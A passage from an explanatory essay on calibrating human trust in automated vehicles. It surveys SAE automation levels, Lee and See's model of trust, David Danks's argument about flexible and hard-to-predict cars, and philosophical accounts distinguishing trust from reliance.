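# Calibrating trust in autonomous vehicles whose decisions are flexible and hard to inspect

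## Trust, reliance and calibration in automated driving

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer does some or all of the driving. It uses data from cameras, and often from radar or laser scanners, to work out a path, then steers, brakes and accelerates to follow it. It is useful partly because it can handle situations that nobody listed in advance, such as a junction where the traffic lights have gone dark. That flexibility also makes it hard to predict exactly what the vehicle will do, and watching it drive reveals little about why it acts as it does. Deciding how far to trust such a vehicle is a problem of trust calibration, which means matching a person's trust in a machine to what the machine can do. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have studied this problem since the 1980s, at first for the operators of industrial plant.

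### Who drives, and who has to trust

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from a society of engineers. It defines six levels by the roles of the human and the system in driving. The examples below follow *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a review by university researchers and BMW staff.

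| Level | Name | Example | The human's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | automatic emergency braking | drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | cruise control that keeps its distance, or lane centring | drives and supervises |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | both of these at once | drives and supervises |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | a traffic-jam chauffeur | may look away, but must take over on request |
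| 4 | High Driving Automation | a driverless taxi in a restricted area | none within that area |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | a driverless taxi anywhere a person could drive | none |

A level belongs to the feature in use, so the same car can run at Level 2 on a motorway and at Level 0 once the driver switches the features off. It also describes the role that the design gives the human, whatever the human happens to be doing. As SAE International explains, a driver who stops watching the road under cruise control is neglecting the role of driver but still has it. (The standard lists "self-driving" and "autonomous" among its deprecated terms, without much effect on how people talk.)

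A supervised car, usually Level 2, has a human driver who must watch the road and take over when necessary. A driverless car, Level 4, has nobody on board who is responsible for the driving. Level 3 falls between them, and carmakers are losing interest in it. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) attributes this to cost, weak demand and liability, which passes to the manufacturer at Level 3 but stays with the driver at Level 2. BMW is dropping its "eyes-off" system from the 7 Series this year, while hands-free Level 2 systems are spreading. According to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Waymo opened the first Level 4 taxi service in 2020, and no system had reached Level 5 by early 2026.

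What a person has to trust depends on their position in or around the car. The driver of a supervised car must trust the automated steering and braking enough to use them, but not so much that they stop watching the road. The driver may also trust the car's warnings, and *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that people who rely on automation miss critical events that the system fails to flag.

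The passenger of a driverless car has no such job, and their main decision is whether to get in. Blind and low-vision people interviewed for *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) found this familiar and compared it with riding in a stranger's taxi. One said, "We hand over trust to somebody else every day," though participants also stressed that this trust had limits.

A pedestrian who encounters an automated car did not choose the car or the trip, and has a few seconds to judge whether the car will give way. Human drivers nearby must make much the same judgment, because an automated car may not drive the way they expect a person to.

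*Trust in automated vehicles* argues that too much trust is the main danger at lower levels of automation. At higher levels, it argues, passengers have nothing to take over and can hardly misuse the system, so the main danger is too little trust, which is less serious. This is reasonable for the people inside the vehicle, but it does not apply to a pedestrian who steps off the kerb believing that a driverless car has detected her.

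### An attitude and an act

Most of this research starts from the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that applied work on trust between people to machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust in this sense is a willingness to depend on someone or something whose failure would harm you, and reliance is the act of depending on it. Philosophers disagree about whether people can properly trust a machine or only rely on it, and the psychological definition doesn't settle this.

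Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that grows out of beliefs about the machine. The attitude shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust and behaviour can therefore differ. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on, and someone stranded at midnight may take a robotaxi without trusting it. A count of rides measures reliance but is weak evidence about trust.

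Overtrust is trust that exceeds what a system's performance warrants, and undertrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See link overtrust to misuse and undertrust, which they call distrust, to disuse. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse comes from some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefits.

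More trust is therefore not a goal in itself, though researchers have sometimes treated it as one. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 938 people about facial recognition and biometric payment, and treated the answer "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible overtrust. That is reasonable, but questionnaire answers can't show overtrust without a separate measure of how well the system performs.

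### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information behind trust in automation into three bases:

- Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past: how often, say, a car has turned left across traffic without trouble.
- Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation at hand.
- Purpose is why the designers built it, and whether people are using it within that intent. Lane centring designed for motorways has a poor claim to trust in a village street.

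The philosopher David Danks makes a related distinction between predictability-based trust, which rests on knowing what a thing will do, and understanding-based trust, which rests on knowing why it acts. Performance chiefly supports predictability-based trust, while process and purpose support understanding-based trust.

People also infer one basis of trust from another. A passenger who has sat through a hundred clean left turns infers that the software is sound. An engineer who knows the algorithm can estimate how it will do on a turn nobody has tried. Lee and See note that trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and fragile when it has only one, and that trust in an agent's motives is less fragile than trust in its reliability alone. They support the last claim with research on close relationships between people, so applying it to cars is plausible but still conjecture.

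### Calibration, one situation at a time

According to Lee and See, trust needs three properties to match a system well. Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the system's capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability; it is poor when a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or mode, and to current circumstances, rather than to the system as a whole.

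Let c stand for a kind of situation, R(c) for the car's actual success rate in it, and T(c) for the success rate a person expects. Trust is calibrated when T(c) is close to R(c) for every c the person may meet. The person overtrusts the car where T(c) is higher than R(c) and undertrusts it where T(c) is lower. Resolution is how much T changes when R changes, and specificity is how finely the person distinguishes between situations. The notation leaves out the stakes, which also affect willingness to rely on the car, so two people who both expect a success rate of 0.95 may reasonably differ about whether to ride in it.

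Suppose that 99% of the junctions on a car's routes are ordinary and that it handles them correctly with probability 0.9999. At the other 1% the traffic lights are dead, and there its success rate is 0.95. (The figures are invented.) The average is

0.99 × 0.9999 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.9994, near enough.

A rider who knows this average and trusts the car equally at both kinds of junction expects 6 failures per 10,000 junctions of each kind. The figures below compare this expectation with the outcome over a million junctions.

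| Junctions | Number | Failures the rider expects | Failures that occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 594 | 99 |
| Dark | 10,000 | 6 | 500 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 600 | 599 |

The rider undertrusts the car at ordinary junctions and overtrusts it badly at dark ones, where failures come about 83 times as often as the rider expects, even though the bottom row looks like perfect calibration. The average also depends on the mix of situations. If a power cut darkens every junction in a district, the success rate there falls to 0.95 even though the car hasn't changed.

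More riding does not quickly correct the error. With these figures, and if failures occur independently, a rider has a better than even chance of passing 1,000 junctions without seeing a failure. The review *Trust in automated vehicles* describes a similar result on real roads (Beggiato et al., 2015). Fifteen drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, read the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off by the fifth and never fell much. Their understanding of the system came to leave out limits they had read about but not met on the road. The study was small and used only one route, but it supports the review's advice to measure experience by the different situations encountered rather than by kilometres.

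Software that tries to measure calibration can repeat the rider's mistake of relying on an average. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that continually estimates the user's trust and its own trustworthiness, subtracts the second from the first, and flags overtrust or undertrust when the gap passes a threshold. They tested it on hiring, financial and legal tasks, over 144 logged steps. One fault they found in their design was that the estimate of trustworthiness started from a global benchmark instead of evidence about the task. The trial did not involve driving, but a benchmark score is an average, like the 0.9994 figure.

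### Trust with the right cause

Even a perfect match between T(c) and R(c) can be luck. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adds the condition that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. For example, two riders might both expect a success rate of 0.95 at dark junctions, one because she has read the test results and the other because he likes the dashboard. Both are calibrated until a software update cuts the true rate to 0.70. She lowers her expectation when the new results come out, but he doesn't change his, so only her trust was warranted.

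The example also shows how to test whether trust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues propose to measure people's trust, change how well the system actually performs, and measure trust again. The size of the shift indicates how much of the trust was warranted. For cars, this experiment should be run in a simulator. Later writers often treat calibration and warrant as the same idea, and Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, report "appropriate", "calibrated" and "warranted" as names for one thing. It is better to keep calibration and warrant separate, because calibration concerns whether trust matches performance and warrant concerns why it does.

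According to Jacovi and colleagues, warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. Trust is intrinsic when a person understands how the system actually reaches its decisions and that process matches their idea of good reasoning. Extrinsic trust is based on the system's behaviour under evaluation, and is warranted only to the extent that the evaluation cases resemble those the system will later face, so a vehicle's record on dry roads is poor evidence of how it will drive in snow.

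*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that people will either blindly accept or entirely reject a perfectly safe system that nobody understands. That seems too strong, since people who know nothing about how the car works could in principle set T(c) from a long record broken down by situation. They would need to know where the car fails. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model that is right only half the time. A user who can tell which cases it gets right has good grounds to trust it on those cases.

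### Why expected success is hard to set

Such a breakdown needs a list of situations, but a flexible car is useful partly because it can act in situations that are on no list. Benk and Sokol call a problem "small-world" when its possible states are known and can be listed, and "large-world" when they are not, and they argue that trust calibration makes sense only for small-world problems. They have decision aids in mind, and calibration suits driving better than most of their cases because everyone counts a collision as a failure. Still, no record gives R(c) for a situation that has never occurred. An observer could use the figure from a similar situation, but would need to know the car's reasons to tell which situations are alike for the software. A car's reasons here are the features of the scene and the internal aims that cause its choice of manoeuvre; the word does not imply that the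 car is conscious. The software may treat a dark junction with a police officer directing traffic like any other dark junction, or as something new, and the car's success at other dark junctions does not settle which. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, doubt that giving people information to calibrate their trust will be enough in the long run for flexible systems in loosely defined tasks. They want machines that also respond to the person and the moment, for instance by communicating a limit as it comes up, which requires the machine to detect its own limits in time.

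## David Danks's argument that self-driving cars undermine two kinds of trust

David Danks, then a professor of philosophy and psychology at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, published *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies* (2016) in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, on 30 December 2016. Uber's test cars had become a common sight in his part of the city that year. There had also been a first death involving what he called an autonomous vehicle. (It was a Tesla whose driver was supposed to be watching the road.) His argument runs as follows:

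1. People trust something if they can predict what it will do, or if they understand why it acts as it does. They can have both grounds at once.
2. People value an autonomous system partly because it can do things that nobody expected but that are justified.
3. Such surprises make the system hard to predict, which weakens predictability-based trust.
4. People work out one another's reasons by assuming that others think roughly as they do.
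5. Self-driving cars do not think as people do, so people who watch one will infer the wrong reasons. This weakens understanding-based trust.
6. The flexible decision-making that makes the car valuable therefore makes it hard to trust.

Danks trusts his computer because he knows how it will function, including when it will break down. He trusts his wife because he knows her beliefs and values, even though she sometimes surprises him. She doesn't know exactly how he will drive, but she trusts him to drive safely because she knows the kind of reasoning he uses.

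The step about surprises depends on a distinction between automatic and autonomous systems. An automatic system carries out a fixed routine, while an autonomous one makes its own substantive decisions and plans, and so can act differently from what people expect. Danks grants that a car would presumably behave similarly each time it met the same environment, and asks in what sense such a predictable car would be autonomous. But a program that always gives the same output for the same input can still surprise people the first time they see that output. Since no two traffic scenes match exactly, this kind of repeatability does little to help a passenger predict what the car will do. In a later interview, Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks tied unpredictability to what the person deploying the system knows. That is a better account, because a car can be predictable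 to its engineers but not to its passengers.

Danks's premises support a slightly narrower conclusion than the one he draws, that trust is difficult when a system is flexible and also reaches decisions in ways people would not guess. Flexibility explains only why the car is hard to predict; it is hard to understand because it reaches decisions in an unfamiliar way. A human taxi driver is at least as flexible as a robotaxi, yet people ride in taxis. An automatic train does not reach decisions as a person would either, but it is predictable because it does the same thing every day. Danks also hedges his conclusion by saying that strong trust based solely on predictability is "arguably" possible only for automatic systems, and that nobody can gain the other kind of trust simply by watching a car drive, which leaves room for evidence from other sources.

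### AlphaGo's surprising move

Danks's example of a justified surprise comes from Go, a board game. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game helped it win that game, but startled the commentators, one of whom checked his screens in case there had been a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to the program five months earlier, says in an account by Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance of a human player choosing the move.

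The example supports both halves of the argument. It shows that a machine's best action may be one that no human observer expects. Danks also cites AlphaGo as evidence that machine learning has advanced by not imitating human thought, so he expects people to misread such systems.

But surprise is not evidence of quality. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, says in the same account that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, and that a move is creative only if it is also effective. Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell which moves were effective. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) describes an early move in the fifth game that looked like a mistake but might have been creative, and AlphaGo won that game as well.

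Go is also a poor model of driving in that it rewards moves the opponent doesn't foresee, whereas surprising other people on the road is dangerous. Most of a car's flexibility goes into doing what a sensible driver would do in a situation that no programmer listed. For example, a car that treats a junction as a four-way stop when the traffic lights are out has made its own decision, but an experienced driver on board would have predicted it. So even when people can't predict a flexible car's behavior from a list of rules, they may still be able to predict it by asking what a good driver would do.

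Cappuccio, a researcher quoted in UNSW Canberra's *Autonomous vehicles*, goes further than Danks, claiming that complex, intelligent behaviour is unpredictable by definition. This is too strong for much of driving. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online wiki, points out that in a very simple, closed domain people may already know the best possible move, so a smarter agent could not surprise them with a better one. Stopping at a red light on an empty road is close to such a case.

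### The ball in the road

Passengers can't reliably predict a self-driving car by asking what a good driver would do if its software and a good driver respond to different things. When a ball rolls into the road, most human drivers slow down because a child may be running after it. Passengers expect a self-driving car to be ready to stop too. But the software may register the ball only as an obstacle and steer around it without slowing. This would alarm the passengers and might endanger a child.

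Passengers can misunderstand how a self-driving car makes decisions well before it swerves. Suppose a hypothetical car steers around any object if there is room and brakes only if there isn't. On Monday, a ball rolls out while a lorry is approaching in the other lane. The car has no room to swerve, so it brakes, and the passenger concludes that it was looking out for a child. On Tuesday, the other lane is empty and the car goes around the ball at full speed. Braking was the right action on Monday, but it led the passenger to a false belief, and seeing the car brake in the same situation ten more times would have strengthened that belief.

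Danks wrote that the car "might" treat the ball this way, and newer systems need not. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) presents PR-Reasoner, a vision-language model (a neural network that takes in images and text and writes text). Given five frames from the car's viewpoint, all from before the hazard comes into view, the model must describe the scene, identify the visible warning sign, infer the danger, and suggest both a response and a command the driving system can use. A car with such a model may well slow down for a ball.

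That would deal with Danks's example but not the problem behind it. A passenger who sees the car slow for a ball will probably assume that it would also slow beside an ice-cream van with a queue of children, but slowing for the ball is weak evidence of that. Experiments are needed to find out how people interpret what a driverless car does.

### From cars to weapons, and two kinds of autonomy

In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) apply the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. They argue that a truly autonomous weapon will not be predictable enough in the changing conditions of war. To trust it, soldiers would therefore have to understand its values, beliefs and dispositions, but armed forces currently buy, train with and deploy weapons in ways that give soldiers no opportunity to do so.

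In slides from a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks call trust based on predictability "thin". It works only in known contexts but is enough for ordinary equipment. Soldiers need "thick" trust in one another, based on understanding, because training can't include every situation they will face. An autonomous weapon is too adaptable to count as equipment and has no human beliefs or desires. They conclude that more autonomy means less trust, at least for weapons of the near future.

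Roff and Danks suggest three remedies, which might be combined: giving the weapon a specialist handler, like a dog handler; training the weapon together with the whole unit; and adopting a new development and purchasing process that ensures everyone understands the system. A robotaxi company could do something similar for its own staff, and the buyer of a supervised car could at least practise with it, but pedestrians get no such training.

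The slides also distinguish planning autonomy from learning autonomy. A system with planning autonomy makes new plans to suit the circumstances, while one with learning autonomy changes over time, so it may respond differently to circumstances it has met before. A car that finds a fallen tree across its lane and works out a route along the verge has planning autonomy. With the same software, it would do much the same tomorrow. If it also revised its software after every trip, it would have learning autonomy, and it might take a different route tomorrow.

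AlphaGo's move and the ball both illustrate planning. Learning creates a further difficulty because it makes old evidence about the car less reliable. A passenger who correctly understands a car with fixed software can rely on that understanding next month, but if the car learns, her understanding may become wrong without her noticing. Today's cars mostly change when their makers retrain the software and send out updates, rather than as they drive. The effect on a passenger can be similar, as with the update that cut the success rate at dark junctions, but an update arrives on a known date and the company can test it first.

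### Predicting the result without the manoeuvre

A passenger may not need to predict the car's manoeuvres, because what matters to her is that it hits nobody and gets her there. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a similar case in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident from the start that they will arrive. If they had set out from another part of town, every turn might have been different, but he would still have predicted that they would reach the airport.

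This is a good objection to the claim that surprises rule out prediction, but in this case predicting the result depends on understanding the friend's aims, abilities and knowledge. Yudkowsky says he must know that the friend wants his passenger to catch the flight, plans well enough to manage it, and knows the city. Danks says people lack this kind of understanding of a self-driving car.

A chess example from Arbital makes the dependence clearer. A player facing Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, assigns a probability to each move it might make next. A second program, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. An unlikely move is good news for her if RandomBlue makes it, but it should worry her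 if Deep Blue does, since Deep Blue has probably found something she missed.

Suppose two cars each brake ten times a month for no reason that the passenger can see. In one car, nine of the ten stops respond to a real hazard that she overlooked, and in the other only one does. She would expect the same number of unexplained stops from each car, but only the first car's stops deserve much trust. She could learn which car she was in by checking the stops against what was on the road, but she could hardly do that from her seat.

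A long safety record can also justify confidence in a car without any knowledge of its reasons. If a fleet has rarely hit anyone over many millions of miles, that is evidence that it is unlikely to hit anyone in the next mile, even if its manoeuvres seem odd. This is still trust based on predictability, but it depends on predicting outcomes, and Danks gives it too little credit in his essay. As Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*, such trust is again less reliable in unfamiliar situations.

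Engineers can also make a result more predictable by limiting the manoeuvres. Take a car that passes a row of parked vans from which a child might run out. Its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a,

where v is its speed, t the delay before it brakes and a its deceleration. With t at half a second and a at 7 metres per second squared (plausible values for a dry road), the car needs about 9 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 21 metres from 50 km/h. If a child steps out 10 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time. The faster one, if it only brakes, reaches her at about 44 km/h. A limit of 30 km/h there would protect her in this case whatever else the planning software chose to do.

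Such limits form a safety envelope, within which the software may plan freely, but it is hard to know when to tighten them. A car that assumed a child was hidden behind every parked vehicle would crawl through most cities. To slow only when a child was likely to be there, it would have to recognise signs such as a ball. *VLM-CASE* (2026) proposes using vision-language models, which have broad knowledge of the world, to adapt the envelope to the context. However, it finds that no existing method of connecting these models to driving has a built-in safety guarantee. The safety of an adaptive envelope therefore depends on how well the system interprets the scene.

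Danks accepts part of this objection in the Increment interview. He imagines telling a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing in advance how it would move through the room or what it would classify as hostile. Its route need not matter much, but it could kill a bystander it wrongly classified as hostile. In this example, he wants the robot to predictably do what the person giving the order intended, which largely concerns results.

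### Understanding a system that does not think like us

Danks is probably right that people usually understand one another by assuming a shared way of thinking, but that doesn't mean they can understand a machine only if it thinks as they do. AlphaGo itself is a counterexample. Late in the game that contained its famous move, it played another that seemed to give Lee a fighting chance. Commentators took it for a blunder because they were thinking of the margin of victory. AlphaGo's designers had built it to maximise the probability of winning, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty. Anyone who knew this could make sense of such a move without thinking like AlphaGo.

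On this view, people need a correct model of the system. Danks makes a similar point in the Increment interview, where he says a person has to understand what a system prioritises and what actions it has available to know whether it will do the right thing in a novel situation. A system can have priorities and available actions without having a human-like mind.

Chhogyal and colleagues build a formula from the two kinds of trust that Roff and Danks describe. They score one agent's trust in another as a weighted sum of two terms, one for the other's past reliability and one for knowledge about it. When there is no history, the reliability term is zero and only knowledge counts. They measure knowledge as the number of values that the two agents share, minus the number of the first agent's values that conflict with the second's.

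The formula shows that knowledge of an agent can support trust even when the minds involved are not alike, but it would handle the ball example poorly. Suppose a passenger values comfort, punctuality, low fuel use and the safety of children. A car that has the first three priorities but none concerning children scores 3 − 0 = 3 out of a possible 4. The formula gives every value equal weight, so a missing value lowers the score by only one point.

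A useful model of a car has to include what it infers from a scene as well as what it prioritises. A car could give children's safety absolute priority and still swerve past a ball because its software did not connect balls with children. Faulty inferences and faulty priorities need different repairs, but they look the same to a passenger.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that trust depends less on transparency or technical knowledge than on familiarity. He writes mainly about military systems and compares the people who operate them to dog handlers. A handler cannot say how a dog's mind works but can sense when the dog is likely to misbehave. He notes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do.

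The comparison shows that familiarity increases trust, but not that it makes trust accurate. Wood concedes in a footnote that owners are not always better at predicting what their pets will do, and that prediction needs some technical knowledge. Dogs are also a doubtful counterexample to Danks because their mistakes often come from fear or excitement, which people know from their own experience, while an AI system's mistakes may come from a programming error or bad training data.

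Wood wants handlers to become familiar with a system by being present during its training and trying to trick or break it, so that they learn where it fails. A company's test drivers could do that, but a passenger who hails a robotaxi twice a week cannot. Even an expert handler, he says, cannot be sure how a system will behave in a new environment, which is where understanding was supposed to help most.

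### Building a car that thinks like a driver

Danks mentions that customers, or society at large, could insist on cars with human-like psychological features, so that people could interpret cars the way they ordinarily interpret one another. He warns that this would require new algorithms and a massive change in how companies develop the technology. If machine learning has advanced by ignoring human ways of thinking, as he argues, such cars might also drive worse.

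Part of that difficulty has eased since 2016. Vision-language models learn from huge collections of web text and images, so they pick up associations like the one between balls and children without anyone designing an artificial psychology. But they are slow, and *VLM-CASE* lists the delay as a practical concern when a large network is part of the control loop. Also, even if a model writes that a child may follow the ball, that may not be why it slows the car.

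If a car only partly resembles a human driver, its careful, humanlike behavior in everyday situations invites passengers to assume that it will behave the same way in all others. They might overtrust it more than a car that was obviously strange. But no one would want a complete copy of human psychology either, with its inattention and bad temper. Designers would have to decide which parts of human reasoning people rely on when they interpret a driver, and reproduce those faithfully enough for the interpretation to hold in rare cases.

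If a correct model of a car is enough for understanding it, some of the people who have to trust the car don't need it to have a human-like psychology. Engineers have time to learn how an unfamiliar system works. Regulators can demand evidence, and Danks later helped propose that they approve such cars in stages, as they do new drugs. But a pedestrian at the kerb can rely only on her usual ways of interpreting behaviour, so it helps her if the car behaves as a careful human driver would, whether or not anything inside it resembles human thought.

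## Whether a car can be trusted or only relied on

Danks assumes that people can trust machines and offers his own computer as an example. Many philosophers would reply that he only relies on it, as people rely on chairs and seat belts. They think trust is reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what that is, and so about whether anyone can trust a car.

Philosophers usually distinguish trust from reliance by asking which reaction would be fitting if things went wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock, which may disappoint its owner by breaking but cannot betray him, because only someone he trusted could do that.

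Suppose a woman is riding alone in a robotaxi at night, on a route she knows. The car turns off the main road without explanation and spends six minutes in side streets. Then it brakes hard on what looks to her like an empty road. She gets home unhurt, but she can't tell whether the car turned off to avoid a burst water main or because a restaurant pays the company to send passengers past its door. Nor can she tell whether it braked for a cyclist without lights or for a shadow.

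By Lee and See's definition, she trusted the car if she was willing to depend on it even though it might fail. The philosophers' narrower definition of trust matters if she wants to know whether anyone has wronged her.

### Goodwill

The modern debate largely starts from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which argues that trust is reliance on another's good will towards you. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he wasn't keeping time for their benefit. People may also go on relying on someone after trust has gone. Customers whose local shop has sold poisoned food may have to keep buying there, and may now count on security guards to frighten off the poisoner. On Baier's account, this is no longer trust because the customers are relying on the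 poisoner's fear rather than on good will.

Baier's account also includes discretion, which suits a robotaxi rather well. When you trust someone, you leave something you care about in their hands and let them judge how to look after it. Even a child sent to post a letter has some discretion, because if the mailbox is sealed, the parent trusts the child to bring the letter home and not leave it on the ledge. In *Trust*, her Tanner Lectures, Baier (1991) adds that trusting includes giving the benefit of the doubt when a surprise is unpleasant at first, and waiting a while for an explanation. The passenger gives the car the benefit of the doubt if she sits quietly while it takes the side streets.

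Still, Baier would not say that the passenger trusts the car. In the lectures, a "well-programmed robot" is an example of something people can count on to act on cue, and trustworthiness takes more than that. The car has discretion but no good will. Baier does allow that people can trust firms, so the passenger can trust the company. If the company sent her past the restaurant for money, it used its discretion against her, and she may feel betrayed. It could also hide what it had done by blaming the traffic, a danger that comes with any grant of discretion. Saying that she might have liked the restaurant would not excuse the company. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to her, even if she meant it kindly. If the car instead braked for a shadow, the engineers were at worst incompetent, and Baier considers incompetence easier to correct than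 ill will.

But good will seems to be neither necessary for trust nor enough for it. Onora O'Neill points out that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting good will. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. Karen Jones once defended a good-will account of trust but gave it up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she came to think that "goodwill" either means friendly feeling, which is too narrow, or is stretched to cover any positive motive. O'Neill's point is the relevant one for taxis, because passengers expect the company to do its job and few suppose that it likes them.

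### Commitments

Katherine Hawley's account fits that expectation better. She holds that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch, so you get to eat the leftovers. You rely on the colleague, but you have no complaint if there are no leftovers one day. If you had both discussed the next day's lunch and you had said how much you looked forward to it, you could reasonably expect an apology. The colleague's feelings towards you may be the same in both cases.

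Hawley's best argument is that people can decline to rely on something without distrusting it. Nobody relies on a table to tell the time, for example, yet it would be odd to say that anyone distrusts the table. According to a summary by the University of St Andrews, where she taught, Hawley explains that to distrust someone is to believe that they have a commitment and not to rely on them to keep it. A table has no commitments, so not relying on it isn't distrust.

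The car hasn't made a commitment either. Hawley contrasts a person who carelessly breaks a vase with a shelf that collapses under one, and says it would be inappropriate to demand an apology from the shelf. On her account the robotaxi is like the shelf, but the company took a fare and agreed to drive someone home. Whether the company betrayed that passenger depends on what else it committed to. It surely committed to taking reasonable care. It may never have promised the shortest route or an explanation of each turn, and no sensible company would promise that its cars will never brake for a shadow. The paid detour is a harder case. A company that sells a trip home probably leads its customers to expect that it won't lengthen the trip because a restaurant paid it to, whatever the small print says. An advantage of this account is that companies can publish their commitments and outsiders can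 check whether they kept them.

But people often trust without thinking about commitments. An infant trusts its mother before it can understand what a commitment is. The passenger got in and started reading, and may never have considered what the company had committed to. If the hard stop leaves her unable to go back to her book, her attitude toward the car has changed, even though her beliefs about the company's commitments may not have.

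### No longer asking

C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* discusses that change. To trust something to do a job, in this sense, is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will. The attitude consists of two dispositions, one to accept immediately that the thing will work and another to deflect questions about whether to keep accepting it. This kind of trust comes in degrees and can survive an occasional doubt. People can trust a climbing rope or the ground in this way. Nguyen presents it as one form of trust, alongside trust in people's good will or commitments.

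His most persuasive evidence is his own car crash. A driver lost control on a narrow country highway, swerved across it and hit him head-on. Afterwards he thought no worse of the average driver's good will and relied on other drivers just as much, but he could no longer stop wondering about them. It is natural to describe this as "I lost my trust in other drivers", and neither Baier nor Hawley can easily account for it.

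On this view, the passenger trusted the car if she kept reading as it turned off the main road. If she then watches every junction for the rest of the ride, she still relies on the car because she has no other way home, but she no longer trusts it. She may even feel betrayed by it. According to Nguyen, this is because people build the things they trust into their own way of acting, so a failure feels like a failing memory or a shaking hand. He does not claim that the object deserves moral criticism.

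Nguyen thinks that explaining trust in a car as trust in the people who designed it leaves something out. A climber deciding whether to trust an old rope wants to know whether that particular rope is still sound after the use it has had, and the manufacturer's good intentions don't settle that. The same is true of a robotaxi with a cracked sensor. The people who build machine-learning systems also often don't understand how those systems work.

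One objection is that all this is only habitual reliance. Durán and Pozzi (2025) raise it against a similar theory by Andrea Ferrario and colleagues in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical debate. In that theory, a doctor at first relies on a diagnostic program while checking its performance, and comes to trust it once she no longer feels the need to check. Durán and Pozzi ask why reliance should require monitoring at all. Most people rely on their shelves without ever inspecting them, and few would call that trust. Nguyen could agree that what he describes is habitual reliance and still call it trust, so the disagreement is partly about how to use the word.

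A more serious worry is that the unquestioning attitude resists evidence. Nguyen says that reasons must be stronger to reopen the question than to count against the belief. That saves attention but slows calibration. A passenger who has stopped asking how well the car handles dark junctions will not notice that an update has made it worse at them until something frightens her. She loses little by this in the back of a robotaxi, where watching would hardly make her safer, but the same attitude is dangerous in the driver's seat of a supervised car, because the driver's job is to keep asking whether the car is driving safely.

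Nguyen does leave room for more general doubts. A memory researcher may study the failings of human memory all day and still act on her memory of breakfast without questioning it. Likewise, a passenger could read crash reports and stop thinking about them once she is in the car.

### The case for mere reliance

Mark Ryan (2020) thinks that people should stop talking about trust in AI, and should either replace the term "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop it. Durán and Pozzi report that he considers three accounts of trust. In the first, the trusted party is favourably moved by your trust. In the second, they ought to do what you trusted them to do, and deserve blame if they don't. AI systems fit neither account, since they have no motives and cannot bear responsibility. In the third, trusting someone means rationally estimating how likely they are to do what you want. You can trust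 an AI system in this sense, but you can also trust a shelf, and the estimate doesn't explain why anyone should feel betrayed and not just disappointed when the trust is broken.

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, who disagree with this conclusion, set out the usual form of the argument:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or good will, or keeps moral obligations to the person who trusts it.
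2. AI systems have no motives, good will or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

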